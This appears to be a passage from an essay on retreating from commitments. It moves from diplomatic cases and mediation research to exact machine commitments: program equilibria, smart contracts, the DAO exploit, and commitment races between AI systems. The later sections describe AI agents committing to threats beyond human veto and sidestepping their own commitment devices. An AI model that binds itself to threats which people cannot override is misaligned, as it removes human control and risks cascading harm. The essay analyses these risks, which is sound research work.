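Sometimes the apology is the concession in dispute. On January 23, 1968, North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship with a crew of 83, one of whom died in the attack. North Korea demanded that the United States admit the ship had been spying in North Korean waters, apologize, and promise not to do it again. Throughout the 11-month standoff, the American government maintained that the ship had been in international waters and said it could not apologize for something that had not happened.

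The USS Pueblo crisis ended on December 23, 1968, when Major General Gilbert Woodward repudiated a confession written by the North Koreans and then signed it for the United States. At Panmunjom, in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, he read out a statement that the document contradicted the American position and that his signature could not alter the facts. He said he would sign it "to free the crew and only to free the crew." The North Koreans had accepted this arrangement beforehand, and they released the 82 surviving crew members that day. Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared it to paying a kidnapper with a check after telling him that you have stopped payment on it.

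Anyone who also heard the American repudiation could learn nothing from the apology about what the *Pueblo* had done, because the United States had explained that it would sign regardless of the facts. The apology also had little value as a promise about future conduct. But the North Korean government controlled what its people heard and could show them the signed apology and confession without the repudiation, while the Americans could quote the repudiation to their own public. Neither government had to persuade the other.

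Because the United States repudiated the document aloud, signing it did little damage to the credibility of the American version of events. It may still have hurt the country's reputation for resisting pressure, since other governments could see that holding a crew for 11 months had made the Americans sign a document they considered false.

### The Hainan letter

The United States and China managed a similar dispute in 2001 with a single text. On April 1, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island without permission. China detained its crew of 24. Each government blamed the other's pilot for the collision. China demanded an apology, and the United States said it had done nothing to apologize for.

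On April 11, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave China's foreign minister a letter asking him to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that the Americans were "very sorry" for their loss. Prueher also wrote that they were "very sorry" the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not accept blame for the collision, and left discussion of its causes to a meeting a week later.

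In English, a person can be sorry about a death without having caused it. American officials said that their letter expressed regret and sorrow and was not an apology. Chinese state media used the phrase *shenbiao qianyi*, which readers would understand as a deep apology, and so could report that China had obtained one. The crew left Hainan the next day.

The expression of regret over Wang's death was sympathy, which did not commit the United States to anything. The regret over the landing came closer to a real apology because it implied that a foreign military plane should normally have permission to land, a rule both governments accepted. The letter also described the landing as an emergency. Contrite tit-for-tat breaks down when the parties disagree about who offended first. The United States avoided this problem by apologizing, at most, for the part of the incident that nobody disputed.

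Because the letter was ambiguous, it could do little to change later behavior. It contained no promise to stop surveillance flights near China, and the United States resumed them within weeks. The lack of a promise was one reason the American government could accept the wording, but it also meant that China received an apology without the assurance that usually makes one valuable.

### Apologizing for a threat

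All of these ways to apologize assume that the other party wanted the rule or promise to hold, which isn't true of the target of a threat. If A threatens to attack B, B stands firm and A backs down, B is relieved and has no grievance about the broken commitment. A could hardly tell B that it was sorry for not attacking and would certainly attack next time. A could apologize for making the threat, but this would affirm a rule against such threats and make A's next one harder to believe.

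Ho's signal also works against A here. A sincere apology shows goodwill, which makes a promise more believable because its recipient wants to know that the maker cares about him. But goodwill weakens a threat, which is more believable if its maker seems willing to do harm. In the game of chicken, B should stand firm only if it thinks A is more than 90% likely to yield. If A's remorse raises B's estimate from 85% to 95%, B will stand firm in the next standoff instead of yielding.

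Paying compensation could make this worse. Suppose A gives B 3 units whenever it drops a threat. B's payoff from standing firm when A yields rises from 1 to 4, so B should now stand firm if the chance that A will yield is above about 69%. A loses more by yielding than it did before, but still only 4, compared with 10 in a breakdown, so the payment doesn't commit A to carrying out its next threat either. After a broken promise, an apology that requires a sacrifice persuades the recipient that the promiser won't lightly break another, but here the payment rewards B for resisting.

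This argument rests on the logic of the game and has little direct evidence. The president in Levy and colleagues' experiment gave a reason for dropping his threat but did not apologize. A government that made a threat by mistake and doesn't expect to need another may also gain more from B's goodwill than it loses by appearing less firm.

Many threats are also promises to someone else. When Rome failed to defend Saguntum against Hannibal, it broke a promise to an ally as well as an implied threat to Carthage. A government in that position can apologize to its other allies, who wanted it to keep its word. Compensating them with money would do nothing to restore the threat. Stationing troops on an ally's border would be a large enough sacrifice to make the apology believable, and it would also make the next threat harder to abandon.

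## Mediators who supply the excuse

A government that apologizes to the target of a threat makes its next threat harder to believe. But if a mediator has proposed the settlement, the government can say that it conceded for the mediator's sake. According to the literature review in *The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention* (Bigoness, 1974), in 1954 the American labor economist Clark Kerr listed help with a "graceful retreat" among a mediator's main contributions to industrial disputes. Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator can't impose terms, so both sides can refuse them.

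### Why the same concession costs less

When a government concedes, its opponents and voters have to guess why. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it is weak, meaning that it would accept any terms. Suppose also that a firm government would accept a direct demand from its opponent only 10% of the time, but would accept the same terms from a respected mediator 60% of the time, because it wants to keep a good relationship with the mediator. Observers should then raise their estimate that the government is weak to 91% if it concedes to its opponent, but only to 63% if it concedes to the mediator.

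These numbers are invented, but they show that the excuse works only if observers believe that firm governments defer to this mediator. If observers think the mediator merely passed on the opponent's demand, their estimate goes back up to 91%.

A mediator can also spare both sides from conceding first. Suppose a union demands $2 an hour, the employer offers $1.60, and both would settle for $1.80. If the union proposes $1.80, the employer may conclude that it would take even less. *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) quotes John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former US Secretary of Labor, on this problem. Dunlop's solution was to ask each side separately whether it would accept a package if the other did. If one refuses, the mediator keeps the other's acceptance secret, so it doesn't weaken that side's position. Dunlop said it was not unusual for a mediator to get both acceptances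 and then tell the two sides that they already had an agreement.

Pruitt and Johnson (1970), in *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, tested whether mediation makes conceding less humiliating. In their experiment with 96 undergraduates, negotiators made substantial concessions when a mediator suggested a settlement halfway between the two sides' positions. They also conceded more when they were short of time and when the other person had moved quickly toward agreement.

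Conceding usually made the negotiators feel personally weak. The mediator's intervention relieved that feeling, most of all for people who were badly torn about whether to concede. This supports the idea that a mediator protects face, but only in how the negotiators saw themselves, since an opponent could still have thought them weak. The halfway point is also an obvious place to settle, so some negotiators may have conceded because of the number itself rather than the mediator's authority.

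### Political cover

Political scientists call this kind of excuse political cover when a leader uses it at home. A president who gives up a disputed valley in negotiations has chosen to do so, but if an international court awards it to the neighboring country, he can say he is obeying the law.

Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, looked for this motive in nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. They expected leaders to prefer a court or an arbitration panel to direct negotiations when a voluntary concession would do them the most political harm at home. Consistent with this, leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the dispute mattered a great deal to the public.

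This shows which leaders went to court, but not whether the ruling then protected them. They may also have had other motives, since governments that answer to a strong opposition are often democracies, which may trust courts more. In a companion article, Allee and Huth (2006) compared political cover with two other explanations for why governments settled dozens of territorial disputes by law in the twentieth century. One was a realist explanation, which stresses power and security. The other was that the law offers a focal point, a solution that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to accept it.

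A mediator's proposal gives a leader weaker cover than a ruling, because the leader could have rejected it. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) suggests that a proposal can still help by obscuring who is responsible for a disappointing outcome or by signalling to the public that compromise is prudent. The second effect resembles that of expert agreement in Levy and colleagues' experiment and of UN mediation in Quek and Johnston's.

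Beardsley found that in international crises since World War I, mediation was more likely when leaders faced higher potential audience costs for seeking peace, and when the parties were more inclined to make concessions. Severe fighting also made mediation more likely, but in the most severe conflicts governments seemed to need less political cover. A public that has seen heavy casualties may already accept that its leaders have a good reason to compromise.

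### Syria's chemical weapons

In September 2013 Russia gave both the United States and Syria a way out of a confrontation. President Barack Obama had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States blamed the Syrian government. Ten days later, Obama announced that he had decided on military strikes but would first ask Congress to authorize them. By early September he seemed likely to lose the vote.

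On September 9 a reporter in London asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry answered that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but wasn't about to. The State Department said Kerry had been speaking rhetorically. But within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed that Syria place the weapons under international control, and his Syrian counterpart, who was in Moscow, welcomed the idea. The proposal may have been less improvised than it looked, because Obama and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had discussed a similar idea at a summit a few days before.

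The next day, Obama asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote. Kerry and Lavrov announced a detailed framework on September 14. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

Assad told Russian state television that he was giving up the weapons because of Russia, and that American threats had not influenced him. Obama said that the threat of force had helped bring about the offer. The two accounts can't both be true, but each leader mainly needed to convince his own side, as with the Hainan letter.

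Russia supplied Assad with arms and opposed the strikes, so it was far from neutral. That probably made Assad's excuse more believable, because he had obvious reasons to defer to an ally he depended on. Obama's excuse relied more on the content of Russia's proposal. He had threatened to punish an attack, and the agreement instead removed weapons that Syria could have used in another. He could call that a better result than the strikes would have achieved.

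The agreement gave Obama only partial cover, because many critics in the United States and among its allies still thought he had failed to enforce his red line. It also did not end chemical attacks in Syria. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

### The Greenland tariffs

A more recent retreat involved a mediator with much less to offer. On January 17, 2026, President Donald Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries, starting on February 1 and rising to 25% in June. The tariff would last until those countries agreed to let the United States buy Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. Four days later, Trump met NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Trump then announced that the two had formed "the framework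 of a future deal" on Greenland and the Arctic, and that he would not impose the tariffs.

Rutte had no authority to give away Danish territory, and Denmark's government still said its sovereignty was not negotiable. Trump had withdrawn the threat without getting the purchase he had demanded. But he could present the withdrawal as a response to progress in a meeting with the head of NATO, rather than as a concession to Denmark. He also gave few details of the framework, which made it hard to compare with his original demand.

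Trump had other reasons to retreat. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, and European governments were discussing retaliation. He may already have wanted to drop the tariffs, in which case Rutte supplied an excuse but didn't change the decision.

### Whether mediators cause agreements

The same doubt applies to statistics about mediation. Fanning cites figures from the political scientist William Dixon, who found that mediation occurred in 13% of the phases of international disputes between 1947 and 1982. Mediated disputes were 47% less likely to escalate and 24% more likely to end peacefully than disputes that nobody tried to manage. But Beardsley's results suggest that governments accept mediators more often when they are already inclined to concede.

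Comparing settlement rates in mediated and unmediated disputes can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 50 of 100 disputes the leaders are ready to compromise, and 80% of these end in agreement with or without a mediator. In the other 50, only 20% do, again with or without a mediator. If mediators take part in 40 disputes of the first kind and 10 of the second, 68% of mediated disputes end in agreement, compared with 32% of the rest, even though mediation has no effect. If governments instead call in mediators only for the disputes they find hardest to settle, the comparison can make mediation look less effective than it is.

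Random assignment removes this problem. Fanning describes a 1991 experiment by Emery and colleagues with parents fighting over custody of their children. Of the cases randomly assigned to mediation, 89% settled out of court, compared with 28% of the others. Mediation also halved the time it took to agree. This is strong evidence that mediators can help, although it doesn't show that they did so by helping the parents save face. They may have calmed the parents, acknowledged their grievances or established facts that both could accept.

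Similar evidence comes from the American wholesale used-car market, where *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020) analyzed hundreds of thousands of negotiations between companies. Employees of a third company mediated every negotiation by phone and were assigned almost at random. The best mediators were about 23% more likely to close a deal than the worst, and more experienced mediators tended to do better. Because every negotiation had a mediator, the comparison shows that a mediator's skill matters, but not how the companies would have done without one.

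### Why a mediator should sometimes stay silent

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, argue that a mediator who has no power or private information and only carries information between the parties adds nothing. The parties have as much reason to lie to the mediator as to each other, so they could reach any mediated result by talking directly.

Fanning (2021), in *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining*, shows that Dunlop's method can help when bargaining takes place over time, but only if the mediator sometimes fails to announce a deal that both sides have accepted. An example from the 2019 draft works as follows:

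1. Two parties have to divide a dollar, and each demands 75 cents. There is a 25% chance that a party is inflexible and will never accept less. Otherwise it is flexible but pretends not to be.
2. A flexible party can tell the mediator in confidence that it would accept an even split. An inflexible party never does.
3. If both parties confide, the mediator proposes 50 cents each with a fixed probability. In all other cases the mediator says nothing.
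4. If the mediator is silent, each party can hold out or accept the 25 cents that the other has left it. Waiting makes the money worth less to both.

Without a mediator, a party that reveals its flexibility has to give in at once, because its opponent may be inflexible and can wait. Flexible parties therefore pretend to be inflexible and concede only gradually. After losses from delay, each expects just 25 cents, the same as if it had given in at the start.

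Now suppose that the mediator always announces a deal when both have confided. If A confides and hears nothing, it learns that B did not confide. If flexible parties always confided, A would conclude that B was inflexible, give up and take 25 cents. But then a flexible B would do better by keeping quiet, since it would get 75 cents instead of 50. Flexible parties therefore can't be relied on to confide, and Fanning proves that such a mediator doesn't change the outcome at all.

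If the mediator sometimes withholds the deal, A can't tell from the mediator's silence whether B has confided too, so A holds out for a while. A flexible B that kept quiet would then have to wait for A to give in, which makes keeping quiet less attractive. The table shows the effect for different probabilities. The 79% row is Fanning's example, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Chance that the mediator announces a deal both accept | After silence, chance that the opponent is inflexible | Value of keeping quiet if the opponent is flexible | Do flexible parties always confide? | Each flexible party expects |
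|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 39 cents | Yes | 34 cents |
| 79% | 61% | Just under 50 cents | Yes | 40 cents |
| 90% | 77% | 59 cents | No | – |
| 100% | 100% | 75 cents | No | 25 cents |

A party that confides in the mediator gets 50 cents when the mediator announces a deal, so confiding is worthwhile only if keeping quiet is worth no more than 50 cents. If the mediator announces a deal 79% of the time, flexible parties get most of the possible benefit. They would expect 44 cents if everyone could see who was flexible. When half of all parties are inflexible, the mediator can announce a deal at most 38% of the time, and flexible parties expect 30 cents.

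The silence can also be accidental, because the mediator may misunderstand a hint or a message may get lost. But a mediator who wants a quick success will be tempted to announce every available deal, and if the parties expect this, they will stop confiding in the mediator. Fanning therefore suggests not rewarding mediators for early agreements, and notes that they usually charge by the hour. A human mediator might struggle to withhold a deal at random, but a program could do it reliably.

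The case against always announcing deals depends on what prevents agreement. In Fanning's model, a flexible party could always accept the other's demand, though it would rather not. Fanning contrasts this with earlier work by Jarque and colleagues, in which buyers and sellers may not have that option. For example, a seller who needs at least $2 publicly demands $4, and a buyer who can pay up to $3 publicly offers $1. Neither can accept the other's terms, but both would gain from a price of $2.50. A mediator who announces that price as soon as both accept it makes possible a deal they would never otherwise have reached, which gives them more reason to confide in the mediator.

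Both models assume that people calculate their interests precisely. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, an experimental study by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, suggests that mediation may be fragile when they don't. In theory, a mediator could make peace more likely, but in the lab, small departures from truthfulness caused much more conflict.

### Waiting for the mediator

People who expect a mediator to propose the halfway point have a reason to open with tougher demands. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and B demands 60, which leaves 40 for A. The halfway point gives A 55 if A demands 70, and 65 if A demands 90. B has the same incentive, so both may end up demanding nearly everything. A halfway proposal would then still give them 50 each, but they would be much further apart if the mediator failed.

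Negotiators who care about looking strong have another reason to delay a concession if making it feels weak now but won't once a mediator has suggested it. Johnson and Tullar (1972) found a pattern that fits this in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*. They compared bargainers who expected a nonbinding suggestion, a binding decision, a choice between their own final proposals, or no intervention. Bargainers with a high need to save face, whom a mediator's excuse should help most, were more conciliatory when they expected no intervention.

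Bigoness's own experiment, a simulated contract negotiation, had a similar result. Pairs who expected no third party settled 11 contracts. Those who expected a mediator settled only 2 of 20 before the mediator was due to step in, compared with 7 of 20 for voluntary arbitration and 10 of 20 for compulsory arbitration. The pairs expecting a mediator also exchanged the fewest offers. A mediator might have settled many of the remaining contracts, so 2 of 20 isn't mediation's success rate. In both experiments, people who expected help made less progress without it, but neither result shows that they opened with tougher demands.

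The harm from expecting a third party also depended on how far apart the sides began. Pairs that began close together left fewer issues unresolved when they expected arbitration than when they expected a mediator or no third party, but among pairs that began far apart, those expecting no third party did best. In Fanning's model, by contrast, mediation may help most when the demands are far apart. But the basic model fixes those demands in advance, so it leaves out the possibility that parties ask for more because they expect a mediator.

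A mediator can weaken each side's incentive to demand more by basing the proposal on something other than the two demands, such as what similar firms pay in a wage dispute. Asking for another dollar would then not change the proposal. It is harder to stop people from waiting for the mediator before they concede, because the excuse a mediator provides is valuable only if conceding without it would leave them worse off.

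## Which retreats an exact machine commitment removes

A mediator can help only a party that is still free to accept a proposal. A union leader who promised her members $2 an hour can listen to a mediator and sign for $1.80. A program that rejects every wage below $2 will also reject the mediator's figure, unless its programmers made an exception for that case. The program's commitment is exact, meaning that its conditions and actions are precise, others can check them, and the actions happen automatically. An artificial agent could make an exact commitment by letting others read its source code, or by handing assets to a contract that runs on a blockchain.

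### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a person can't make her cooperation depend on what the other person is doing at the same moment, but a program can. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a solution that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. Suppose both submit this one:

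```
if the other program's code is identical to mine:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Both programs cooperate. If a player switches to a program that always defects, the other program detects the different code and defects too. With the payoffs used earlier, the player who switched gets 0 instead of 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is called a program equilibrium. The players don't have to trust each other or expect to meet again.

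The test for identical code is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, two programs meant to cooperate will both defect. Later designs respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. One by Caspar Oesterheld (2019) usually simulates the other program and copies its move. Occasionally it cooperates without simulating anything, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

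Di Giovanni and Clifton treat this degree of transparency as an ideal that current systems can't reach. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise wrote that it had not yet found practical applications. One obstacle is that advanced AI systems are neural networks, whose code consists largely of numbers from which people can tell little about what the system will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares this to the difficulty of understanding the nematode *C. elegans*. Researchers have a complete map of its 302 neurons but still can't explain most of its behavior.

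An agent could get around this by leaving the commitment to a separate device simple enough for others to understand. But the intelligent agent might still arrange its surroundings so that the device never triggers. Simple devices also suit threats better than complicated bargains, according to the same post, and they work badly in situations their designers didn't foresee.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

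A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and check, so no single owner can alter it. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that transfers assets when its conditions are met. Instead of making his bet, Schelling's house buyer could lock up $5,000 in a smart contract that would pay the money to a stranger if he bought the house for more than $16,000.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) proposes using such contracts to let AI agents make credible commitments. Trading programs already use them with large sums at stake. A contract can easily confirm a payment on its own blockchain, but it can't check whether a shipment of grain reached a port, so it has to rely on someone's report. Proving that a decision came from a particular neural network also takes a lot of computation. In 2023 this was feasible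 only for small models, about the size of GPT-2, and it added 10 to 20 times the normal running time.

### What each retreat needs

People's four ways of backing down depend on different features of their commitments. Exactness affects each of them, but not always completely.

| Retreat | What it needs | Effect of an exact commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting the commitment | Vague terms | Removes it for everything the terms cover |
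| Giving a reason | Discretion to act on the reason | Removes it, unless the code already allows for that reason |
| Apologizing | The ability to breach | Removes it if a breach is impossible |
| Accepting a mediator's proposal | Freedom to follow an outside voice | Removes it, unless the code allows for a mediator or someone can change the code |

Eisenhower's policy on Quemoy was vague enough to fit either fighting or staying out. A program, by contrast, needs a condition it can evaluate, such as whether more than 500 troops have landed by noon. If 501 have landed by noon, nobody can deny that the condition has been met, although the parties may still argue about who counted the troops. An agent can still concede on something the code leaves out. If a union's program requires $2 an hour but has no rule about vacation, the union can get its $2 and give up a week of vacation.

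A leader can use new information to retreat from a commitment only if they are still free to act on it. Suppose a program will attack any ship that crosses a line, and its owner learns that the approaching ship is carrying refugees. That is a good reason not to attack, but if the code has no condition about passengers, the program will attack anyway. After the ship has sunk, the owner can still explain that the program was badly designed, which may limit the damage to the owner's reputation.

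Apology works differently because it comes after a breach. An agent that can't break its commitment can apologize only for having made it or for the harm it did by keeping it. But many exact commitments penalize a breach without preventing it. In the game of chicken, suppose A locks up a deposit that it will lose if it yields. A deposit of 5 is too small to keep A from yielding and then apologizing, so it also won't make B give way. A deposit of 12 would make B give way, but if B can't, A won't yield either and the two will crash.

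A person can convince an opponent with a threat and later use a good excuse to reduce the penalty for backing down. An exact deposit doesn't allow this, because any deposit large enough to convince B is also large enough to hold A to its threat.

The certainty also has an advantage. A party that sees in time that the other side's commitment is certain does best to yield, whereas a commitment that might fail can tempt that party to commit too.

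A mediator can still propose terms to two programs, but the programs can accept only if their code allows it. If the owners can replace the programs, the mediator can talk to the owners instead, and they can use all the usual ways of saving face. But the commitment then lasts only as long as the owners are unwilling to change it, so an owner who wants it to be credible has a reason to give up the power to replace the program.

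### What people lose when contracts can't bend

Legal scholars have noticed a similar problem with smart contracts in business. In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, Sklaroff (2017) argues that ordinary contracts are usefully flexible because their language can be ambiguous and the parties can choose whether to enforce them.

His example of useful ambiguity is a contract with a sales agent. Listing everything the agent should do would make the contract absurdly long, and requiring him only to "sell the product" would specify too little. The parties can instead require "commercially reasonable efforts" and let a court decide later, based on the facts, whether he made them. A smart contract needs fully defined terms at the start, which makes it expensive to write when the future is uncertain.

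The sociologist Karen Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, adds that people often don't want their contracts enforced exactly as written. She draws on Stewart Macaulay's 1963 interviews with businessmen, who left many terms vague even when a lot of money was at stake. They worried that insisting on every detail would signal distrust and spoil a relationship they hoped would last. When a partner broke a term, they often let it pass.

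If a supplier's truck breaks down and the parts arrive a day late, the customer can normally waive the penalty. A smart contract without a waiver function will collect it even if both companies would prefer to waive it.

Levy describes a similar case in subprime car loans, where some lenders installed devices that remotely disabled a borrower's car as soon as a payment was late. A lender who has to go to court or send someone to repossess the car will often wait, which gives the borrower time to find the money. But she also says automatic enforcement could help people who can't afford to sue when someone breaks a contract with them.

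Neither Sklaroff nor Levy studied threats. Flexibility is less clearly valuable for threats than for promises, at least until the threat has failed. Business partners who overlook a late delivery both want the relationship to continue, but someone who lets a threat lapse may lose credibility.

### The DAO

In 2016 users of the Ethereum blockchain had to decide what to do when an exact contract produced a result that most of them hated. The contract belonged to The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts instead of managers. The fund's published terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

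In June an attacker found that the code paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker wrote a program that repeatedly requested the same money before the balance changed. The program moved about a third of the fund's ether (Ethereum's currency), worth tens of millions of dollars, into a separate account, where the fund's rules froze it for several weeks. The code had run exactly as written, and someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this made the money rightfully his.

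The contract gave the investors no means of appeal, but they could appeal to the people who ran Ethereum. In July most of them adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could recover it. Levy describes this "hard fork" as a retrospective change to the code governing the blockchain, and notes that some critics thought the affair showed the whole model was not viable. A minority rejected the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

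Schelling anticipated this possibility when he discussed the house buyer's bet. He wrote that most contractual commitments "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation" to a third party. He added that a buyer could bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. A blockchain resembles a bet with thousands of people, but in The DAO's case enough of them wanted to undo the result, and the freeze gave them time to organize.

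A standoff between two artificial agents might not attract the same help. Few outsiders would rewrite a public ledger to rescue two companies from a failed negotiation, and they couldn't if the programs acted within seconds. Rescues also make later commitments less credible, because an opponent who expects the community to cancel disastrous commitments has less reason to believe the next one.

### The race to commit

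Exact commitments may be dangerous even before a standoff begins, because whoever commits first gains an advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them meet, each wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

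An agent commits "first" here if the other agent learns of its commitment while still deciding, even if it didn't commit earlier in time. The agent that is still deciding then does best to give way. An agent can avoid that position by committing before it has thought much about its opponent. If it waited and learned more, it would make a better commitment, but it would also be more likely to discover that its opponent had made a commitment it had to give way to.

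In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war.

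Two respectable standards of fair division can conflict. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could hope for, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units between them. Each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as attempted extortion.

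People also disagree about fairness, but they rarely go to war over it. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be worse at avoiding conflict. A program can commit itself permanently by changing its own code, while few people can make themselves resolve to do something for life. Others may also find the program's commitment easier to verify. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and threats between them could be so destructive that concern for reputation would no longer restrain anyone. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and imagines how badly this would have gone if she could have made binding commitments.

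He doesn't claim this outcome is likely, and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. His argument also depends on how agents learn about one another. In principle, a blockchain could keep agents from unknowingly making conflicting commitments by recording all commitments in order, so that each new contract could check for an earlier one. But Sun and colleagues point out that whoever decides the order of transactions can see the others' moves and insert their own just ahead of them. An agent might also flood the network with messages to keep a rival's commitment from arriving. Agents would therefore still race to commit first, by competing for influence over the ledger.

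### Rigid and mistaken commitments

Hammond and colleagues cite Kokotajlo's race as one of several dangers of letting AI agents make commitments. They call this ability dual-use because the same tools make both an agent's promises and its threats believable. An agent that can verifiably erase private information is a safer negotiating partner. But ransomware works better if the hackers can bind themselves to restore the victim's files after payment.

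They argue that a threat may be credible only if no human can intervene, so a government that wants to be believed has a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The machine may then act on a false alarm. It may also trigger other machines' commitments, and the damage could spread through a network of agents that had no quarrel with one another.

The main example is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed or disabled its leaders. The Soviets seldom mentioned it to outsiders, which is odd for a deterrent. A secret commitment has all the risks of a public one, but an opponent who doesn't know about it has no reason to be more careful.

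Hammond and colleagues also describe an accident in Iraq in 2003, when an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. The system was not enforcing a threat, so the accident is limited evidence about standoffs. But it shows that a human veto may fail in practice, especially when the human has a minute to decide and less information than the machine.

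Agents with strong powers of commitment were not yet widespread when Hammond and colleagues wrote, so the argument that they increase the danger rests on theory and on analogies with older machines. Other theorists think better-designed commitments would avoid much of the danger.

### Commitments that depend on the other side

Schelling's buyer and seller lost their sale because each signed an unconditional letter before reading the other's. Suppose the buyer had instead written "$16,000, cross my heart, but $17,500 if you have signed a letter too", and the seller had written the same with $19,000 in place of $16,000. The sale would have gone through at $17,500 even if the letters had crossed in the post. Programs that read each other can use far more complicated conditions, so they need not lose a deal by committing at the same moment.

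But the two letters must contain the same second price. If the buyer had written $17,000 and the seller $18,000, they would still have no sale. This problem looks serious because, as Di Giovanni and Clifton prove, players with the right conditional programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure while the others tried to punish it. These include every efficient outcome, but also very unequal ones. Each party can therefore submit a sensible program for the outcome it prefers, and the two programs may not match.

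Private information creates another difficulty, which Di Giovanni and Clifton illustrate with two countries on the brink of war. In a version with invented numbers, the countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country 2 has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that Country 2's army is strong.

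A weak Country 2 would accept 20, since war would give it 30 − 10, but a strong one would accept no less than 50. If Country 1 offers 50, it avoids war and keeps 50. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when Country 2 is weak and gets 40 − 10 = 30 from a war when Country 2 is strong, for an average of 67.5. So Country 1 offers 20, and the two countries fight whenever Country 2 is strong. Making the offer conditional on Country 2's program doesn't help if Country 1 can't learn anything about the army from the program.

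Country 2 could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defenses that Country 1 could attack. Di Giovanni and Clifton make the disclosure conditional as well. Country 2's program reveals the army's strength only to a program that is committed to an agreed settlement and won't exploit the information. Country 1 might then keep 45 and give a strong opponent 55, which is better for both than war.

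In theory, this solves the problem of private information if the information can be verified, the programs are compatible, and the commitments cover every way the information could be misused. If Country 1's program controls its army but not its intelligence service, for example, Country 2 should still refuse to show Country 1 anything.

### Yielding for a reason that others can read

An agent whose code others can read could remove some of the doubt about whether it conceded out of weakness. Suppose its code makes it concede only when its power supply has failed, and an independent meter confirms the failure. Its next opponent can read this rule, see that the power is back on, and conclude that the agent will stand firm. The agent's reason for retreating is therefore more convincing than that of a leader who merely says that circumstances have changed.

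An agent's reason for backing down has to be something that its opponents can't bring about. If its code makes it yield to anyone who committed first, a concession shows everyone how to beat it, even though it isn't a sign of timidity. The next opponent will commit earlier. A person's judgment is harder to exploit this way because nobody can read the exact rule behind it.

Private information weakens this defense too. Without the independent meter, others can't tell a real power failure from a faked one, so the code reassures them no more than a politician's excuse would. If the opponent has already made an unconditional commitment, it won't respond to any explanation. A readable reason can protect the agent's reputation in later standoffs, but it helps in the current one only if the code allows the agent to yield.

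### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Another proposal tries to remove the reward for committing first. Suppose two agents have 10 dollars to divide, and B considers 5 each to be fair. A commits to an offer of 6 for itself and 4 for B, and both get nothing if B refuses. B could accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. A would then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, so it would have done better to ask for 5. B doesn't need to commit before A does, as long as A can predict B's policy.

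The same rule works for larger demands, with a lower chance of acceptance. In the 100-unit example, suppose an opponent would get 50 by proposing a fair split but commits to demanding 80 instead.

| B's response to a demand for 80 | A expects | B expects | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 80 | 20 | 0% |
| Accept slightly less than 62.5% of the time | Slightly less than 50 | About 12.5 | About 37.5% |
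| Never accept | 0 | 0 | 100% |

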